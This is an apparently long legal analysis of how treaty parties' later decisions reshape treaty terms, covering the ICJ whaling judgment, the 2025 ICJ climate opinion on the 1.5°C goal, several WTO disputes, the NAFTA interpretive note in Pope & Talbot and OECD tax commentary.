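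This test is objective. Neither a government's own view of its programme nor its officials' private motives settle the matter, so the government has to explain the basis for its decision. Japan first argued that the Court could intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith, but near the end of the hearings it agreed that the question was whether the decision was objectively reasonable. The standard the Court applied was therefore not entirely unwelcome to Japan, as Australia's rule on lethal methods would have been.

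Killing whales was not unreasonable in itself, since both sides agreed that researchers could not examine stomach contents any other way. The main problem was how many whales Japan planned to kill. JARPA II roughly doubled the minke target of the first programme, though their aims overlapped considerably, and Japan launched it before the Scientific Committee had completed its final review of the first. Experts for both sides agreed that the method for choosing the minke target lacked transparency.

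Japan justified the larger numbers partly by the need to model how whale species compete for food. But its whalers took no humpbacks and very few fin whales, and Japan did not revise its aims or methods. The International Court of Justice also noted that JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 and that Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. Those papers used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims.

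### A duty to co-operate

The resolutions still had some effect. The Court held that members have a duty to co-operate with the IWC and its Scientific Committee, and so should give "due regard" to recommendations that call for an assessment of non-lethal alternatives. Japan therefore had to consider non-lethal methods, but it could still choose lethal ones when non-lethal methods were available.

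A judge asked Japan what analysis it had done before setting its targets. Japan referred to a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement among scientists and an unpublished 2007 paper about the first programme, which described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research. The Court found little analysis in either document, and considered this difficult to reconcile with Japan's duty.

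It is hard to tell how much the resolutions affected the outcome. They were the first of the Court's three reasons why the research plan should have analysed non-lethal methods. The others were Japan's own policy of killing no more whales than necessary and twenty years of progress in non-lethal techniques. Even without the resolutions, the Court might well have ruled against the programme because of its unexplained targets.

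On 31 March 2014 the Court held by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits fell outside Article VIII. The whaling therefore broke the zero catch limit and, for fin whales, the bans on factory ships and on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary. The sanctuary ban did not bind Japan for minke whales, because Japan had objected to that part of the Schedule. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and to grant no more under JARPA II. Australia also wanted a general order against whaling that was not for scientific research, but the Court saw no need for one because every member already had a duty to refrain from such whaling.

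### Objections from both sides

Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia appointed as a judge for this case because the Court had no Australian member, agreed with the main finding but would have given the resolutions more weight. She wrote in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* (2014) that resolutions some members vote against cannot be evidence that the parties agree on a meaning. But they "have some consequence", particularly when a large majority adopts them, because they express members' shared interests. Each member must consider them in good faith. A government that wants to license research whaling need not accept the Scientific Committee's assessment, but it must be genuinely willing to reconsider its plans.

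This is close to the majority's "due regard", but Charlesworth is clearer about why a resolution can still matter to a state that voted against it. The resolution helps to define what co-operation involves, though it does not determine what the treaty means for that state. The majority did not say whether the same duty applied to resolutions that Japan had opposed.

Charlesworth disagreed more sharply about the consensus texts. She read them as making lethal methods a last resort, because guidelines from 2008 required an assessment of why non-lethal methods were insufficient. She also relied on the precautionary approach, the principle that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious environmental harm. The Court's reading is closer to the wording of the 1986 text, but hers fits the guidelines better, since the required assessment would have little purpose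 if neither method had priority.

Charlesworth and Judges Sebutinde and Bhandari also dissented from the Court's thirteen-to-three finding that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for review. The majority found that Japan had submitted the research plan before granting the first permit and that the plan contained the required information. Charlesworth thought co-operation required more. She objected that Japan had started the second programme before the review of the first, had shown no meaningful consideration of non-lethal methods or collaboration with foreign scientists, and had kept relying on the original plan after its practice changed. Bhandari likewise concluded, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, that Japan had complied in form but not in substance.

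Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf voted against the main finding, and Japan's pleadings contain a serious case for that side. Article VIII lets the government issuing a permit set its conditions, and it does not mention reasonable sample sizes or scientific output. Japan argued that the licensing state is best placed to evaluate a research programme, and that a court should check the integrity of the decision-making process but not review the decision itself.

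The Court held that a government has discretion over whether to grant a permit and on what conditions, but cannot decide conclusively that the whaling is for scientific research. This reading is sound because otherwise a government could pass off any hunt as research. The Court was less convincing when it disclaimed any role in scientific policy and then examined in detail how Japan had chosen its sample sizes. Because it never defined scientific research, governments still had to guess how many whales a future programme could reasonably take.

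### Japan's withdrawal

*Landmark Ruling on Whaling from the International Court of Justice* describes confusing reports from Japan after the judgment, which at first indicated full compliance but later suggested that Japan might stop briefly and then launch a new Antarctic programme that would again kill whales. The judgment left room for this because the Court had only expected Japan to take account of its reasoning before granting new permits. Japan eventually left the convention. Lent (2019), the IWC's executive secretary, confirmed in *Withdrawal of the Government of Japan from the International Convention* that the withdrawal took effect on 1 July 2019.

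The withdrawal is weak evidence that pressing an interpretation on an unwilling party drives it out. The Court had refused to hold Japan to the majority's reading of Article VIII, and Japan stayed for another five years. Japan had also been considering its membership for much longer. According to IISD's account of the 2007 meeting, a Japanese proposal to allow whaling by four coastal communities clearly lacked the required majority and never came to a vote. Japan's deputy commissioner, Joji Morishita, then questioned whether the country would continue to take part. That dispute was about catches under the moratorium, a valid amendment that Japan had eventually accepted, and no reading of the research exception would have settled it.

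The resolutions may still have contributed to Japan's withdrawal, since two decades of criticism are unlikely to have made membership more attractive. But their effect cannot be separated from that of the moratorium, the lawsuit and Japanese politics. Norway's case is weak evidence that the moratorium was the main cause. Norway had opted out of the ban and could whale commercially as a member, whereas Japan had given up its objection.

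The case shows the limits of what the majority could gain without Japan's consent. The resolutions and the duty to co-operate could oblige Japan to consider non-lethal methods and explain its choices, but only while it remained a member. Japan left just over five years after the judgment, and from then on the moratorium, the duty to co-operate under the convention and the "due regard" that the Court had required no longer applied to it.

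## The Paris Agreement: a risk threshold sharpened by later decisions

Australia could not rely on most of the whaling resolutions because Japan had not supported them. The parties to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, adopt decisions by consensus, so the International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not face that obstacle when it considered the treaty's temperature goal. In July 2025 it held that two decisions of the conference of the parties had made 1.5°C of warming the main goal, although the treaty also sets a looser one. This is probably the closest a court has come to letting parties tighten a numerical risk threshold through ordinary decisions.

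### Two temperatures in one sentence

Under Article 2, the parties aim to hold the rise in the average global temperature to "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. On a plain reading, "well below 2°C" is the goal and 1.5°C is an aspiration. Each party sets its own share of the work in a climate plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", and submits a new one every five years.

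The scientific case for the lower figure then grew stronger. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, found discernible differences between the impacts of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. At Glasgow in November 2021, the parties recognised that the impacts would be "much lower" at 1.5°C and resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to that level.

In December 2023 the parties completed the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the treaty requires every five years. They encouraged each other to submit emission targets "aligned with limiting global warming to 1.5°C", in the light of different national circumstances. They also recognised that staying within this limit would require cutting global greenhouse gas emissions by 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030, and by 60 per cent by 2035.

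### How the Court reached 1.5°C

Law students started a campaign, later led by Vanuatu, to have the ICJ clarify what states must do about climate change. The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) reproduces the Court's unanimous answer of 23 July 2025. An advisory opinion is not binding, but it is an authoritative statement of law, and the law it states may be binding.

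The Court said in paragraph 184 that a COP decision can have two legal effects. It can create binding obligations if the treaty says so. For example, Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement requires governments to supply information about their climate plans in accordance with the parties' decisions. It can also be a subsequent agreement on the treaty's interpretation, if it meets the International Law Commission's 2018 test of "agreement in substance". Article 2 does not let the parties reset the temperature goal by decision, so the Court had to treat the change as interpretation.

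In paragraph 224, the Court wrote that 1.5°C "has become the scientifically based consensus target". It quoted the Glasgow and stocktake decisions and held that both expressed agreement in substance on the meaning of Articles 2 and 4. It concluded that 1.5°C was the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal", and added that this was consistent with Article 4(1), which requires action to cut emissions to follow the "best available science".

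So the science supports the Court's reading, but the legal basis for that reading is the parties' agreement. This matters for any treaty with a risk threshold, because if new evidence alone could change the threshold, a scientific panel could tighten every government's obligations without any government's consent.

### What followed for national plans

The Court rejected some states' argument that the content of a climate plan was "self-defined" or a matter for each government's discretion. Article 4(3) provides that each new plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", and the Court read "will" as a requirement. It then used the temperature goal to interpret "ambition", holding that each plan must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the goal and that all the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

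Governments must exercise "stringent" due diligence in preparing their plans, though the standard varies with a country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. The Court also applied the goal to climate finance, which developed countries must provide at a level that allows the parties to achieve the aims of Article 2.

At one point the Court described the treaty's purpose as holding warming "to below 1.5°C". That is firmer than the treaty, which refers to efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the Glasgow decision, which repeats that language.

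Other courts have used the finding. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, reports that in January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled for residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court held that Dutch climate policy was unlawful because it did not contribute equitably to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and cited the ICJ's opinion among its reasons for using that figure. A Brazilian court relied on the opinion in August 2025 in a case about licences for coal-fired power plants, but a higher court overturned its decision and a ruling on the merits is pending.

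### Did the parties agree to this?

Rajamani, a law professor at Oxford, thinks there are compelling reasons to give 1.5°C more legal weight, but that the Court did not provide them. In her view, the Court correctly stated the test of agreement in substance but did not apply it to the two decisions. The parties might have agreed to drop the "well below 2°C" part of the goal, or only to take 1.5°C more seriously. She finds no sign that they agreed to drop it, since both decisions reaffirmed the full range.

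The wording of the decisions supports her. The Basel and ozone parties had stated that they were interpreting their treaties. At Glasgow the parties resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, which they had already promised in 2015, and in 2023 they "encouraged" each other to submit better targets. These read more like statements of ambition than interpretations of Article 2.

It is also uncertain whether every party agreed in substance, since the Court did not examine whether the consensus reflected actual agreement. It had interpreted the consensus texts in the whaling case more strictly.

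The Court also cited no state practice to support its finding on 1.5°C, although it did cite practice elsewhere in the same opinion. To show that commitments in the UN's 1992 climate convention are binding, it pointed to the emission inventories that governments regularly submit under that convention. Similar evidence for 1.5°C would have been hard to find, because most countries' targets for 2035 are not compatible with that limit. This reduces the weight of the two decisions, although it does not prove disagreement, since a government can accept a goal and do too little to meet it.

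Whether the Court interpreted the treaty or modified it depends on how much it meant by "primary". Both figures are in Article 2, and a world that stays within 1.5°C also stays well below 2°C, so aiming for the lower figure first is a fair interpretation. The Court went further by requiring that all the plans together be capable of meeting 1.5°C. That turns a promise of effort into a standard for judging plans, and leaves the words "well below 2°C" with very little effect.

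The Court said that later decisions under the 1992 convention, including the adoption of new agreements, are meant to interpret the convention's obligations, not modify them. It did not apply this distinction to the 1.5°C finding. If a treaty contained only one figure, such as a computing threshold for AI, its parties would have no second figure to prefer and would find it harder to present a change as interpretation.

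Judge Tladi, in a declaration attached to the opinion, reached the same result from the treaty's science-based approach. He argued that, given current science, keeping "well below 2°C" as the main target would "undermine the object and purpose of the Agreement". This reasoning avoids the question of what delegates agreed at Glasgow. But it gives the parties less control over the threshold, because a court could apply the same argument after the next scientific report whether or not they had decided anything.

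Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted to take the Court's method further. They treated the stocktake decision as a subsequent agreement on the need to move away from fossil fuels, which governments should reflect in their plans. Rajamani objects that the parties heavily hedged the passage on fossil fuels and have not repeated it since, though the hosts of later conferences pushed hard for them to do so.

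The finding on 1.5°C has defenders too. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, treats it as central to the opinion and stresses that the Court relied on established science as well as the parties' decisions. She thinks the finding made the figure legally pivotal as well as scientifically necessary. A contributor to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog welcomes it as guidance on which of the two goals to follow. Such guidance is useful, since a government drafting a plan could not easily aim at both, but its usefulness does not show that the parties had already settled the question.

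### Belém, New York and Antalya

The parties had their first chance to endorse the Court's reading at COP30, in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, but the decisions do not mention the opinion. *Reinforcement or Resistance?* (Venn 2026) reports that references to it became a new red line. Venn attended as an observer and also volunteered for a charity that advises poorer countries' delegations.

In talks on help for countries already harmed by climate change, both developed and developing countries mentioned the opinion, and Vanuatu regretted that there was no consensus to recognise it. The Arab Group replied that the opinion was not binding and that the climate treaties still governed the process, which was about co-operation and not litigation.

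The main Belém decision reaffirmed the full temperature goal, including "well below 2°C". Rajamani considers this a rejection of the Court's reading "at worst" and "studied indifference" at best. The decision also mentioned 1.5°C thirteen times, one more than the stocktake decision, so the parties still cared about the lower figure. They may want to keep 2°C as well because the world is likely to pass 1.5°C within a few years, and governments would otherwise have to admit that they had missed their only goal. Judge Brant of the ICJ was more positive and saw the Court's opinion reflected in the Belém texts even though they do not mention it, according to Climate.Table's *COP30* (2025).

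The opinion's supporters did better at the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. On 20 May 2026 it voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution backing the opinion. allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Firmin (2026), in *UN Climate Resolution*, reports that the Trump administration had campaigned to block it.

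The vote shows broad political support, but it does little to fix the weakness in the Court's reasoning. Several opponents, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, are parties to the Paris Agreement. They voted on the whole opinion, so they may not object to the 1.5°C finding in particular. But their votes make it harder to say that every party accepts the Court's reading.

Vanuatu told delegates at COP31 in Antalya that the opinion must guide the talks, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026). The conference ended on 22 November 2026 without a main decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting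 on wording that many developing countries opposed. On either account, the parties could not agree to repeat a commitment that two judges had treated as a settled interpretation since 2023.

### Have negotiators become more guarded?

Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, two American climate lawyers, warned in September 2025 that the opinion might have "unintended chilling effects on the conduct of global climate diplomacy". Delegations often reach consensus by accepting vague or aspirational phrases that each can explain differently at home. If a court may later treat such a phrase as an agreement on what the treaty means, a cautious government has reason to contest or refuse it. A government that wants stronger obligations has reason to push harder for it, which also makes consensus more difficult.

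Lang and Koecke, in *Rising to the Occasion*, reply that climate change is too urgent to give up the help of courts in clarifying the law. They also think the Court was careful, because it set out general duties and avoided judging particular states. This is a good defence of the decision to give an opinion, but it is not evidence of whether delegations now draft differently.

Before COP30, the law firm DLA Piper also expected the opinion to influence how parties negotiate (*The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change and implications for COP30*, 2025). Delegations' conduct since then fits these predictions but does not confirm them. Venn notes that a Belém decision on climate finance does not contain the word "shall" and describes the work as "non-punitive and non-prescriptive". Delegations had resisted references to both the opinion and the article that obliges developed countries to provide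 money. But Venn traces such caution to the 2015 negotiations, when the parties stated that the article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. Harjeet Singh, a climate campaigner, thought the Arab Group's main fear was liability for producing fossil fuels, a different concern from the legal effect of COP wording.

The evidence from Antalya is more suggestive. According to Chatterjee and Kung, who rely on unnamed sources and are critical of the EU, negotiators from several developing-country groups told the Australian minister leading the talks to leave out anything that lacked consensus. One country asked the organisers to stop producing these broad political decisions. Another negotiator suggested that the hosts could issue a declaration in their own name and keep formal decisions for matters everyone agreed on. The negotiators' stated concerns were consensus and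 the effect on their economies, not the ICJ. But a declaration by the hosts alone could not legally be a subsequent agreement among the parties.

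## Trade and investment treaties: technical terms before tribunals

The International Court of Justice found an agreement on 1.5°C in two climate decisions without looking closely at whether either decision interpreted the treaty. Tribunals at the World Trade Organization have usually examined this question more closely. WTO agreements contain phrases such as "reasonable interval" and "sound recording distribution services", and for almost 25 years a member could take a dispute over their meaning to a panel and then appeal to the Appellate Body. Sometimes the members had already adopted a decision on what the words meant, but in other cases the judges had to apply the words without one to a product that nobody had in mind when they were written.

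### Six months for a "reasonable interval"

In June 2009 the United States passed a law banning clove cigarettes, among other flavours. The ban took effect three months later, which Indonesia, an exporter of clove cigarettes, complained was too soon. Article 2.12 of the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade (the TBT Agreement) requires a "reasonable interval" between publishing a product rule and applying it, so that foreign producers can adapt. The agreement does not specify a length, but at Doha in November 2001 ministers decided by consensus that this phrase "shall be understood to mean" normally at least six months, except where waiting that long would make the rule ineffective.

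Indonesia argued that the Doha decision was a formal interpretation under Article IX:2 of the agreement that set up the WTO. That article lets the members' highest bodies adopt interpretations by a three-fourths majority of all members. For an agreement on goods, they must act on a recommendation from the council that oversees it, and they may not use the power to undermine the amendment rules. Indonesia could not point to any such recommendation. The panel suggested that this was a matter of form and might not defeat Indonesia's argument.

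In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the WTO Appellate Body held that a tribunal cannot waive any part of the procedure for adopting a formal interpretation. It reasoned that the procedure is strict because a formal interpretation binds every member in every dispute. Talks in a lower committee could not replace the required recommendation.

The United States then argued that a decision which fails Article IX:2 cannot count as a subsequent agreement either. The argument has some force, since strict procedures achieve little if ministers can skip them and get much the same result. The Appellate Body replied that the two have different functions. Article IX:2 lets members adopt interpretations that bind every member, whereas a subsequent agreement only guides a tribunal, whose ruling binds only the two sides. The decision qualified as a subsequent agreement because it came after the treaty and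 its terms expressed a common understanding that members accepted. The judges did not think "shall be understood to mean" could be merely hortatory, as the US Environmental Protection Agency had called the conditions on methyl bromide set by the ozone treaty's parties.

A better answer to the American objection is that Article IX:2 lets three-fourths of the members bind the rest, so the rest need a procedure to protect them. They do not need that protection from a subsequent agreement, because it requires every member's acceptance, and the Doha ministers had acted by consensus.

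The Appellate Body added that a tribunal must read the six-month period into Article 2.12, but that this period does not replace or override the article's words. The distinction made little difference in practice, because Indonesia only had to show that the interval was shorter than six months. The United States then had to prove that the matter was urgent, that Indonesian producers could have adapted sooner, or that a six-month wait would have made the ban ineffective.

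The United States argued that extra time would have made no difference to the producers, who had not changed their products even sixteen months later. The judges thought the lack of change suggested that the producers needed more time. The United States also said that Congress wanted to reduce youth smoking as much as practicable, but this did not explain what harm another three months would do. The United States lost on this point. The burden of proof had depended on a number that is not in the treaty.

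Later panels have not insisted on a particular form. Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on access to medicines, quotes a panel that gave similar weight to the 2001 Doha Declaration on patents and public health, even though ministers had called it a declaration rather than a decision.

### Guidance from a technical committee

A body need not consist of ministers to adopt a subsequent agreement. *US – Tuna II* (2012) concerned American rules on which tins of tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Under the TBT Agreement, members are expected to base such rules on relevant international standards, and Mexico said that one already existed, written under a regional agreement on dolphin conservation, the AIDCP. The WTO Appellate Body had to decide whether the AIDCP was an international standardizing body. The TBT Agreement requires membership of an international body to be "open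 to the relevant bodies of at least all Members".

In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers, on which every member sits, adopted by consensus a set of principles for developing international standards. An earlier panel, in a dispute about sardines, had called these principles a policy statement of preference. The Appellate Body now held that they could count as a subsequent agreement, partly because the committee had wanted to "clarify and strengthen the concept of international standards". The principles bore directly on the meaning of "open", which the committee had said meant open without discrimination and at every stage of a standard's development.

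After its signature period, states could join the AIDCP only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The judges accepted that this might be true if an invitation followed automatically from a request, but Mexico had not shown that it did. So the AIDCP was not an international body, and the United States had no duty to follow its definition.

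The committee's decision probably did not change the result, since a body that can refuse applicants is not "open" in any ordinary sense. Both sides had also relied on the principles, which made it easy to give them legal weight. But the principles are phrased as what standards bodies "should" do, which is weaker than the Doha wording. Delegates who accepted them as good practice in 2000 might not have expected them to help define a treaty term twelve years later.

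### A promise with an end date

The WTO Appellate Body had set a limit to this method in *EC – Bananas III* (2008). The European Communities, as the EU was then called in the WTO, had committed to admit 2.2 million tonnes of bananas a year at a duty of €75 a tonne. The Bananas Framework Agreement, annexed to this commitment, stated that it "shall apply until 31 December 2002". In 2001, WTO members granted a waiver so that the Communities could admit bananas from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries duty-free. In 2006, the Communities replaced their previous system with a duty of €176 a tonne on other suppliers, and Ecuador complained.

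The panel thought the promise had been due to expire in 2002 but that the waiver had extended it. It classified the waiver as a subsequent agreement on the "application" of Europe's commitments, which Article 31(3)(a) covers along with agreements on "interpretation". The Appellate Body reversed this classification. It reasoned that an agreement on application specifies how existing rules apply and does not create new obligations or extend ones that are about to expire. An extension of the kind the panel found would therefore be a modification. The members could have extended the promise through the tariff renegotiation procedure in the trade rules instead.

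The waiver was also an odd place to find an extension. It was meant to release Europe from an obligation for a limited time, and its operative terms dealt with the duty-free bananas. No party had argued before the panel that it prolonged the promise to everyone else.

Ecuador won anyway. The judges reread the annex and concluded that the end date covered only how Europe divided the quota among supplying countries. The quota and the €75 rate appeared separately in Europe's tariff schedule, with no end date, so they had never expired. This was a much safer basis for the ruling than the waiver, because the judges were reading a text that Europe had accepted. But if a treaty's limit does end on a fixed date, *Bananas III* suggests that the parties cannot extend it by adopting a decision on how to apply it.

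### Online music

In other cases the members had adopted nothing that could help interpret the term. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed to open up "sound recording distribution services". It later barred foreign-invested companies from distributing music online. When the United States complained, China said its promise covered only physical products such as CDs.

Dictionary definitions did not settle much in *China – Publications* (2009). China preferred to define "recording" as a thing on which sound has been recorded, and "distribution" as supplying goods to retailers. The panel preferred to define "recording" as "recorded material" and "distribution" as the dispersal of anything of value. The WTO Appellate Body conceded that the panel had not clearly explained its preference, but found no error because the panel had also considered China's meaning.

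The rest of China's list of commitments was more helpful. In the same part of the list, China had limited how foreigners could distribute audiovisual "products" and had excluded motion pictures. Nobody disputed that "motion pictures" meant content and not reels of film, so the exclusion was needed only if "products" included intangible things. China also argued that the plural "videos", in the neighbouring entry, must mean physical copies that can be counted, but the Appellate Body answered that electronic files can be counted too. China could have written that it meant only tapes and discs, but it did not.

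China's most interesting argument was that online music became an established business only after China had negotiated its commitment. The blog post *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) explains that the panel accepted that evidence of what was technically possible or commercially real at the time could be relevant as a supplementary means of interpretation, especially when a country, like China here, had not tied its wording to a standard classification of services. But the evidence did not support China, because companies were selling music online on a limited scale by 1998, and the Chinese government had been considering rules for the business since then.

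The post notes that most countries made their promises in the early 1990s, before online music existed as a business, so the same words might oblige them to do less than China. The Appellate Body avoided this result by treating "sound recording" and "distribution" as generic terms whose coverage can change over time. It reasoned that otherwise the meaning of identical promises would depend on when each country had joined. According to the Taiwanese trade law newsletter 經貿法訊 (2010), the Appellate Body largely upheld the panel on all three issues under appeal, including online distribution.

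The panel's approach gives a country more control, because the country can at least argue that it never had the new technology in view. Under the Appellate Body's approach, a country that uses a general word accepts whatever the word comes to cover unless it writes in a limit.

### Set-top boxes and flat screens

*EC – IT Products* (2010) was about devices that had gained functions since governments listed them. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, a group of WTO members abolished duties on certain electronic goods, including set-top boxes with a communication function and some flat-panel displays. About ten years later, the EU was charging duties of up to 14 per cent on versions with more functions. According to AFP (2010), the EU reasoned that a computer monitor that also worked with a DVD player was a video monitor, and that a set-top box with internet access that could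 record television was a video recorder, so neither was on the duty-free list.

The United States, Japan and Taiwan filed complaints in 2008 that also covered printers that could scan, copy or fax. The US trade representative's office called the duties a tax on innovation. The United States estimated world exports of the affected products at more than $70 billion in 2007.

The panel rejected the EU's arguments. According to Lin's *Systemic Reflection on the EC-IT Product Case*, the panel found from the terms of each concession that the agreement could keep up with new technology. The drafting made this easier. For example, the agreement's entry for flat-panel displays names several kinds of screen and then adds "and other technologies".

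According to Business Recorder, the European Commission said that the WTO report established no general principles and that a comprehensive renegotiation would be better than litigation over a few products. But the EU did not appeal. European Commission records show that the WTO adopted the report on 21 September 2010 and that the EU confirmed in October that it would comply.

The Commission had a point about renegotiation, because the panel could decide that a monitor was still a monitor after it gained a second use, but it could not add a product to the list. Governments had to negotiate additions, and in 2015 a group of them agreed to add about 200 products. As a middle course, Lin suggests that members adopt an "understanding" on how the existing list keeps its coverage as products change. Such a text could serve as a subsequent agreement if it were as specific as the Doha decision on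 six months.

### An appeal court without judges

The Appellate Body no longer gives this kind of guidance. The United States has long complained that the Body added to members' obligations, among other things, and has blocked new appointments. By December 2019 the Body had too few members to hear new appeals. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 countries to fill all seven seats. Around the same time, it appealed a panel ruling on its own clean-energy tax credits to the empty body.

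USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) repeated that the WTO had not addressed fundamental U.S. concerns. In the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), the EU was still pressing for appointments.

Panels still interpret WTO terms and can still cite *Clove Cigarettes*. But a losing government can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot decide the case, unless the two sides have agreed on another arrangement. The American complaint also shows a risk of relying on judges to update a treaty, because a government that thinks a court has modified its obligations may respond by disabling the court.

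### The NAFTA note

The three members of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) could together override arbitrators' interpretations of the treaty. Its investment chapter let a foreign investor bring a claim against a government before a panel of arbitrators. Article 1131(2) made any interpretation by the Free Trade Commission, which consisted of the American, Canadian and Mexican trade ministers, binding on those arbitrators.

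Pope & Talbot, an American timber company, brought such a claim against Canada. Article 1105 promised foreign investments treatment in accordance with international law, "including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 the tribunal held that fair treatment was a duty beyond what international law required, and that Canada had breached it. The arbitrators later admitted that the article's wording suggested otherwise.

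On 31 July, before the tribunal had set the damages, the NAFTA Free Trade Commission issued its *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001), which it presented as a clarification. The ministers declared that Article 1105 prescribed the minimum standard of treatment in customary international law, the law that grows out of states' general practice, and that fair and equitable treatment required nothing beyond that. Canada sent the note to the tribunal without comment.

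In *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2002), the NAFTA arbitral tribunal was suspicious of a note that the ministers called an interpretation. It asked when and by whom the matter had been raised, and whether the ministers knew that Canada would use the note in this case. Canada argued that arbitrators could not question what the ministers called an interpretation, but the tribunal held that it had a duty to check whether the note was one.

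The tribunal doubted the label for two reasons. Customary law is only one source of international law, so the word "customary" narrowed the promise. And none of the more than forty drafts of the article used the word to qualify "international law". Canada had told the tribunal that it could find no negotiating records, and then produced about 1,500 pages of them.

The tribunal wrote that, if it had to choose, it would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation. NAFTA required each country to approve an amendment through its own legal procedures, and the ministers had not asked for that. But the tribunal did not decide the question and treated the note as a binding interpretation. It read "shall be binding" as covering rulings it had already made, and reconsidered its finding against Canada.

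Canada still lost. It argued that customary law had not changed since the 1920s and forbade only egregious conduct. The tribunal thought the standard had evolved, citing more than 1,800 bilateral investment treaties, but found that Canada had breached even the old one. Officials had threatened the company, made burdensome demands for documents without a genuine policy reason and misinformed their own minister, conduct that did "shock and outrage" the arbitrators.

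The tribunal was right about "customary", but its criticism does not apply to the whole note. The ministers also said that fair treatment is part of what international law requires, not an addition to it. That reading fits the word "including" better than the tribunal's first reading did.

Later tribunals were more willing to accept the note. In *ADF v. United States* (2003), the arbitrators declined to treat it as a disguised amendment, because all three parties had told them what the treaty meant. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), the tribunal compared the ministers to a legislature that clarifies a statute after courts have misread it. The dispute shifted to what customary law now requires. In *Mondev v. United States* (2002), the tribunal applied the note but held that it referred to a modern standard, not the one from the 1920s. The ministers had therefore narrowed one vague phrase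 by tying it to another whose meaning also changes over time.

### Changing the rules during a case

The Pope & Talbot tribunal also asked whether it should apply the note at all, given the principle that nobody may be judge in their own cause. Canada, the defendant, was one of three members of the body that had just told the arbitrators how to read the article, and the company, which had already won on liability, had no vote there. The other two members also had an interest in the outcome, since investors had brought claims against them as well.

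On the other side, the power was in the treaty from the start, so no investor could claim to be surprised that it existed. Canada could not have used it alone. A widely used investment treaty usually has some claim pending, so if governments had to wait until none was, they could hardly ever correct a reading that all of them rejected.

The second argument justifies interpretations that affect pending claims, but not ones that reopen a question a tribunal has already decided between the parties. The problem is much less serious at the WTO, where both sides in a dispute are governments and each has a say when members adopt an interpretation.

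Treaty drafters have since dealt with some of these difficulties. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 has "customary international law" in its text, so the question of whether ministers could add "customary" no longer arises. The trade agreement that the EU and Canada signed in 2016 lets their joint committee set the date from which an interpretation binds investment tribunals.

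## Tax treaties and the OECD's changing commentary

NAFTA's ministers could correct the arbitrators because the treaty gave them that power. Most tax treaties bind only two states, and much of the guidance on their terms comes from outside the treaties themselves. The OECD, whose definition of an AI system many laws copy, publishes a model tax treaty with a long official commentary. It has rewritten the commentary many times while the treaties that copy the model have kept their wording, so courts have had to decide whether a new commentary can change how much tax someone owes under an old treaty.

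### A model treaty and its commentary

When a person lives in one country and earns money in another, both may tax the same income. Pairs of countries sign treaties to divide the right to tax it. The OECD (2025) describes its Model Tax Convention as a basis on which members and non-members negotiate, apply and interpret these treaties. The Model is not legally binding, but two governments can copy its articles into their treaty, often word for word. Each article has a commentary, which the OECD's member governments approve together. Governments that disagree with a passage can record their disagreement.

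A change to the Model's articles helps only future treaties, because existing ones keep their text until the two states renegotiate. A change to the commentary has a wider effect, since thousands of treaties already contain the words it explains. The OECD's November 2025 update added one paragraph to the article on settling disputes and otherwise amended only the commentaries, according to BDO's *The 2025 Update on the OECD Model Tax Convention*.

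### Servers and home offices

Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there. Article 5(1) of the OECD Model Tax Convention defines this as a "fixed place of business" through which the company carries on all or part of its business. An office or a factory clearly qualifies, but online commerce made the definition harder to apply.

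OECD members agreed in 2000 on whether a website or server can be a permanent establishment, and added their answer to the commentary in 2003. A website is only software and data, so it has no location and cannot be a place of business. The server that stores the site has a physical location, so a company that owns or rents a server and does business through it may have a permanent establishment where the server stands, even if nobody works there. A company that only pays a provider to host its site normally does not. This follows fairly closely from the treaty's words "fixed" and "place", though the result is a little odd, since a company can choose where to put a server.

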